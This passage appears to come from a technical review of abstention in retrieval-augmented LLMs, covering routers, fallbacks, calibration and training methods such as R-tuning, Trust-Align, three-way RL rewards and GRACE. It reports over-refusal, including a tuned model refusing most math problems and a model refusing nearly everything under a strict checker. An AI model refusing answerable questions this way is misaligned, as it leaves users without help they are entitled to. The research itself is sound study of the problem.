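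It is less clear how well routing would work outside this test. Without retraining, routers for four models reached 84 to 92% accuracy on RAGTruth, which has more natural examples, but this was a simpler test without the conflict category. The F1 score averaged over the two remaining categories was only 0.63 to 0.65, so the routers must have done poorly on at least one category. Accuracy fell when routers trained on prompts with five documents were given prompts with twenty, from 84% to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 86% to 81% for Qwen3 4B. Putting the question before the documents also reduced accuracy.

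This router and the predictors from Zhu and colleagues both require access to the model's activations. A company has that access if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers. If it uses a commercial model through an online service, it normally receives only text, so it has to rely on sampled answers, the model's stated confidence or a separate check of the finished answer.

### Alternatives to refusing

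Once a system has flagged an answer as doubtful, refusing is only one of its options. Filice and colleagues tested two others.

The first was to ask the same model again without the passages. On BioASQ, where the passages lacked the answer to half the questions, this raised accuracy by 10.4% for Llama 70B, 8.1% for Qwen 72B and 3.1% for Llama 8B, but barely raised it for the two Falcon models. On Natural Questions and NoMIRACL, where the passages contained the answer about 82% of the time, most models gained little or nothing.

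The threshold also affects accuracy here. For Llama 3B on BioASQ, accuracy peaked when the system replaced about half the answers, and replacing more than about 70% made accuracy lower than replacing none.

The second option was to pass doubtful questions to a larger model, which costs more but limits the number of expensive calls. With Falcon 3B as the smaller model and Llama 70B as the larger one, checking the finished answer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the other methods, and a much better one than passing on questions at random.

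Filice and colleagues also prove that a better check leads to better results with any fallback that is equally good on the questions the check accepts and those it rejects. This assumption is doubtful for answers from the model's memory, since an obscure fact may be hard both to retrieve and to recall. They acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, but found that violating it didn't change the ranking of the methods.

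A system could also label answers from memory to tell users that no document supports them. Filice and colleagues didn't add labels, so their results show only when such answers are worth giving. Ren's redesigned prompt for the nurse-midwives' assistant included an instruction to give a similar warning, but no nurse used the assistant, so it isn't known whether users would notice such a label or act on it.

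If the passages are insufficient, the natural next step is to search again. Joren and colleagues suggest using the sufficiency label to decide when to do this, but did not test the idea. Huq and colleagues mention two systems, Probing-RAG and SeaKR, that decide using a model's internal states. Searching again can lead a model to answer questions it had correctly refused, or end without any response, as happened in HopRefusalBench. A developer should therefore limit the number of searches and run the same check after the last one.

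A partial answer suits questions with several parts, such as one that asks for a state's capital and population when the passages give only the capital. Filice and colleagues used only questions with one short answer, because a longer answer can be partly supported. Their check could in principle run on each claim separately and remove the unsupported ones. Removing claims would be risky if they depend on each other, as when the passages support a drug's dose but not the warning that goes with it. There is less evidence on partial answers than on the other approaches, and most of it comes from the nurse-midwives' assistant, which had to give first steps along with any referral.

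### When confidence is misleading

Most of these methods depend on some measure of confidence, which is least reliable when the retrieved passages are bad. Deciding whether to answer matters most in those cases.

Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Perfect confidence would score 0, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25. They took confidence to be the share of sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, and left out refusals:

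| Context | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One good passage and nine irrelevant ones | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Confidence was a good guide when the context included one good passage. With only irrelevant passages, it became a worse guide for Llama. For Qwen, it was no better than always reporting 50%, with or without the irrelevant passages. The pattern doesn't hold for every measure. When Llama simply stated its confidence, its score on one version of the question improved from 0.445 without passages to 0.139 with irrelevant ones (lower is better), mainly because the score without passages was so poor.

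*NOVA* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters and found that adding passages with false information to a good one damaged calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) more than adding irrelevant passages did. With the false passages added, average stated confidence stayed about the same as with the good passage alone, so the problem could not be seen from it. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

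Sampling more answers wouldn't help much. If a passage wrongly names Anne Archer as the singer of Tami Lynn's song, the model may well repeat her name in every sample. Uncertainty would then fall, which could lead the two-stage rule to accept the passage. A faithfulness check would also accept the answer, because the passage supports it. Huq and colleagues' router can report a conflict between two documents, but not if the search returns only the false one.

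The checks in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* used the model's own memory as a safeguard and discarded many correct answers because that memory was often wrong. Setiawan suggests looking for evidence outside the model instead, such as agreement among the retrieved passages or a second, independent search, but has not yet tested either.

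## Training models to refuse only when they should

A developer can use a prompt to instruct a model when to refuse, but a prompt can't correct the model when it refuses the wrong question. In training, the developer runs the model on thousands of questions whose right response is known and adjusts its parameters after each mistake. Some models may already be able to tell when to refuse, since Huq and colleagues could often read the right decision from their activations.

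Training can also just make a model more cautious overall, which a sentence in the prompt can do with less effort. Training improves the model's choice of which questions to refuse only if refusals rise much more among the questions it should refuse than among the others.

### Teaching the model to write "I don't know"

The simplest method is R-tuning (refusal-aware instruction tuning). The developer finds questions the model can't answer, replaces their reference answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the new set of answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the reference answer only if all 256 were wrong.

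The label marks a question the model should refuse but doesn't show how to recognize similar ones, so the model may learn to refuse questions in general. Wei and colleagues used R-tuning to train a model on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems and refused 0.7%. Afterward, it solved 2.4% and refused 91.3%.

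Zhou and colleagues studied how irrelevant passages affect what a model knows. They compared R-tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training prompts. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise. In another, the prompts contained good or irrelevant passages, and the target was always the correct answer.

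The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B did when all ten passages were irrelevant. It uses the own-knowledge standard, so a refusal is right only if the model didn't know the answer. The second column is calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Over-refusal | Known questions answered correctly | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
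| In-context, irrelevant passages only | 27.0% | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| In-context, always answering | 0% | 69.1% | No refusals |

R-tuning raised the share of questions the model refused from 36.3% to 71.7%, without making its refusals much more selective. The model didn't know the answer to about half the questions, so refusing at random would have been right about half the time.

In-context fine-tuning on irrelevant passages made the model better at choosing which questions to answer, but most of the benefit came from learning to ignore useless text. This raised the share of known questions it answered correctly from 14.5% to 57.2%. The version that always answered did even better on these questions. Much of what looks like over-refusal in this test is therefore distraction, which a model can learn to resist without learning anything about refusing.

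When one of the ten passages did contain the answer, the untrained model answered 86.3% of the questions correctly and refused none. The model trained on irrelevant passages refused 23.0% and answered about 64% correctly. It seems to have learned to refuse when it couldn't answer from memory, even with the answer in the prompt. The published overall accuracy (78.7%, against 86.3% without training) understates this loss because it still counts a refusal as right if the model couldn't have answered without the passages.

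Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on both kinds of example. It answered about 83% of questions correctly when given one good passage, but refused only 6.0% of questions when all the passages were irrelevant. None of their versions did well in both situations. Combining training with a separate rule for deciding when to refuse may work better. When they added their two-stage uncertainty rule to the model trained on irrelevant passages, over-refusal with ten irrelevant passages fell from 27.0% to 17.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 62.0% to 72.9%.

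Joren and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning of open models, using information about whether the context was sufficient, did not easily reduce wrong answers. After this training, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3 could refuse more often and give fewer correct answers.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Preference training shows the model both a response it should have written and one it should not have, while supervised training shows only the first. If the passages don't give the closing date of the Winter Olympics, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a date. If a passage does give it, the preferred response is the date with a citation, and the rejected one might be a refusal. The training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can penalize both unsupported answers and unnecessary refusals.

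Trust-Align, the method that Song and colleagues proposed along with Trust-Score, works this way:

1. They collected about 10,000 questions and combined them with good and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts.
2. GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses from the reference facts in the documents. Where the documents supported none of those facts, the preferred response was a refusal.
3. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answered the same prompts and made mistakes on about 41,000 of them. It answered 13,067 prompts it should have refused and refused 8,786 it should have answered. The other mistakes were wrong claims and bad citations.
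4. They ranked the faulty responses by severity and kept the worse half, which gave about 19,000 pairs.

They compared this with a refusal prompt, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. Adding the refusal instruction reduced Llama 2 7B's answer rate on ASQA from 94.3% to zero. The instruction affected stronger models much less. GPT-4's rate fell from 92.7% to 86.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered slightly more questions with the instruction than without it.

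The share of questions answered doesn't show whether a model refused the right ones, but the other published scores make it possible to work this out. On ASQA, the passages supported at least part of an answer to 610 questions and didn't for the other 338:

| Model | Method | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal prompt | 98% | 99.7% |
| | Supervised training on the preferred responses | 20% | 51% |
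| | Trust-Align | 32% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary prompt | 1% | 14% |
| | Refusal prompt | 18% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary prompt | 2% | 17% |
| | Refusal prompt | 4% | 29% |

The refusal prompt was useless for Llama 3 because the model then refused almost everything. Trust-Align made it about twice as likely to refuse an unanswerable question as an answerable one, but supervised training on the preferred responses alone had already achieved most of this improvement. The model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses refused 119 more questions than the supervised one, and 73 of those were answerable. On this question set, adding the rejected responses mainly made the model refuse more often, although it also improved the model's citations.

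GPT-3.5 with a refusal prompt was about as selective as the trained Llama 3, so prompting a stronger model can sometimes work as well as training a weaker one. But on ELI5 and on QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers, the trained Llama 3 had a better refusal score than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The training examples have to include unanswerable questions. When Song and colleagues left them out, both Llama models they trained answered every question on ASQA.

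Llama 3 trained with Trust-Align was also more cautious on unfamiliar questions. ExpertQA was not in the training data, and the passages supported an answer to only about 31% of its questions. By the same kind of calculation, the model refused about 93% of the unanswerable questions, but also about 62% of the answerable ones. A company's own questions would probably be unfamiliar too, so the company should measure over-refusal on them before relying on results from public question sets.

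### Rewarding a refusal more than an error

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a checker scores them. Many developers use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues instead give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

The difference matters because of how their training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of the group:

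advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four responses to each of two questions. It doesn't know the answer to the first, which is about the Citrus Bowl, and it refuses twice and names the wrong team twice. It usually knows the answer to the second, which is about when the Winter Olympics ended, and it gives the right date twice, refuses once and gives a wrong date once.

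| Question | Response | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus Bowl | Refusal (two) | 0 | +1.00 |
| | Wrong (two) | 0 | −1.00 |
| Winter Olympics | Correct (two) | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| | Refusal | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.51 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, all four Citrus Bowl responses score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. On the Olympics question, it learns to avoid refusals as strongly as errors. Over many questions, the model learns to guess. With the three-way reward, it learns to refuse the Citrus Bowl question and answer the Olympics one.

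A refusal scores 0, so its advantage is positive when the group average is below zero, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This is the threshold rule with L = 1. Unlike R-tuning, the method needs no fixed list of unknown questions, because each new group of responses shows the model's current performance.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of questions made for testing retrieval systems, and tested it with retrieved documents on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average for those three, which are Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue:

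| Method | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: refused | Other sets: correct | Other sets: wrong | Other sets: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 34.0% | 57.6% | 8.4% |
| R-tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 8.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 40.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |

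The three-way reward gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than prompting did, so there was no trade-off on these totals. The results for the right-or-wrong reward show that part of the gain came from the model learning to answer better.

Comparing the two rewards isolates the effect of teaching the model to refuse. On CRAG, training with the three-way reward produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than training with the right-or-wrong reward, which gives a break-even L of about 0.18. The break-even L was about 0.29 on the other three sets, compared with 0.84 and 1.9 for the changes in prompt wording that Setiawan and the Meta researchers tested. On net, about 84% of the answers lost on CRAG were wrong, compared with only about 40% of the answers given under the right-or-wrong reward. The second premise in the case for strict instructions, that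 most of the lost answers would have been wrong, clearly holds for these refusals.

The developer can also set the price of an error during training. If a refusal earns r points, answering pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG:

| Reward for a refusal | Answer if p exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
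| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for refusing from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the answers the model stopped giving were correct, which fits the theory's prediction that it would stop giving answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0, but they judge the results by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which gives both equal weight (L = 1). A hospital that gave wrong answers three times the weight (L = 3) would prefer 0.5.

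The result depends heavily on how answers are checked. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and essentially none correctly, and refused the rest. This is probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, and refusing becomes the best strategy when the checker marks most attempts as wrong.

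Larger models have less to gain. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average across the four sets, while correct answers stayed at about 51%.

The three-way reward doesn't depend on whether the passages support an answer. It gives full credit for a correct answer from the model's memory, so it suits a travel company better than an insurer.

### Rewarding answers that stay within the passages

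An insurer could instead use a reward that depends on the passages. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models in two stages. In the first, the models saw only answerable questions. They earned points for correct statements and correct citations and lost points for bad citations. In the second, half the questions were unanswerable, and the models also earned up to 1 point for refusing those and 0.5 for attempting the answerable ones.

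Models trained in this order scored better on refusals than models trained with either stage alone, for all three model families and all three question sets. This may be because refusing is an easier way to earn points than answering for a model that can't yet use the passages well.

The effect of training depended on whether the model reasoned before responding. Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning answered only 1 to 4% of questions before training and 100% afterwards, so it had not learned which questions to refuse. Models with reasoning generally answered between 50% and 80% after training, and their refusal scores rose by about 15 points on average. Reasoning may help because the model can work out whether the passages contain an answer before it responds.

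Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward that judgment directly. The model must either quote the supporting evidence or state that the evidence is insufficient. The reward has four levels:

- 0 if the response has the wrong format
- 0.5 if the format is right but the judgment about the evidence is wrong
- 1.5 if the model correctly judges the evidence insufficient
- 1.5 plus a bonus if it correctly judges the evidence sufficient, where the bonus depends on how closely its quotation and answer match the references

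The training data came from running several search methods on each question. Half the examples included the supporting passages, and the other half had distracting passages instead, so that the model couldn't recognize an unanswerable question just by its topic.

They compared GRACE with Trust-Align and with ARENA, an earlier method whose reward did not allow for missing evidence. The table shows Qwen3-4B, tested on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers:

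| Training | HotpotQA: correct, answerable | HotpotQA: refused, unanswerable | QASPER: correct, answerable | QASPER: refused, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Trust-Align | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

Trust-Align refused nearly all the unanswerable questions in HotpotQA but answered few of the others correctly. Even when Zhao and colleagues supplied only the supporting passages, it got just 21.2% right. They describe the model as too reluctant to answer, though their scores for answerable questions don't separate refusals from wrong answers. Trust-Align's training data contains neither HotpotQA nor ExpertQA, so the HotpotQA result may be a more extreme case of the caution the model showed on ExpertQA.

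ARENA's reward, by contrast, gave the model no reason to refuse, so the model made up answers when the evidence was missing. An 8-billion-parameter version released by ARENA's developers refused none of the 204 unanswerable HotpotQA questions.

GRACE improved the choice of which questions to answer much more on QASPER than on HotpotQA. On QASPER, it raised correct refusals by almost 33 points and lowered correct answers by less than 5. On HotpotQA, it improved both only slightly, because the untrained model was already fairly good with three worked examples in its prompt.

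The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed. On HotpotQA, GRACE raised the model's correct answers from 27.4% to 88.9% but halved its correct refusals, from 89.2% to 44.6%, so much of the change was a shift from refusing too often to answering too often. The bonus for answering may have contributed. If the expected bonus is one point, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance that the evidence is sufficient exceeds one in three. Zhao and colleagues tested only small models and trained each one once, so chance could explain some of these differences.

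GRACE also lets the model add an answer from its own knowledge after stating that the evidence is insufficient. This resembles the labeled reply that might suit a travel company, but the reward does not depend on whether the added answer is correct. A developer who wanted to show such answers to customers would also have to reward their accuracy or check them separately.
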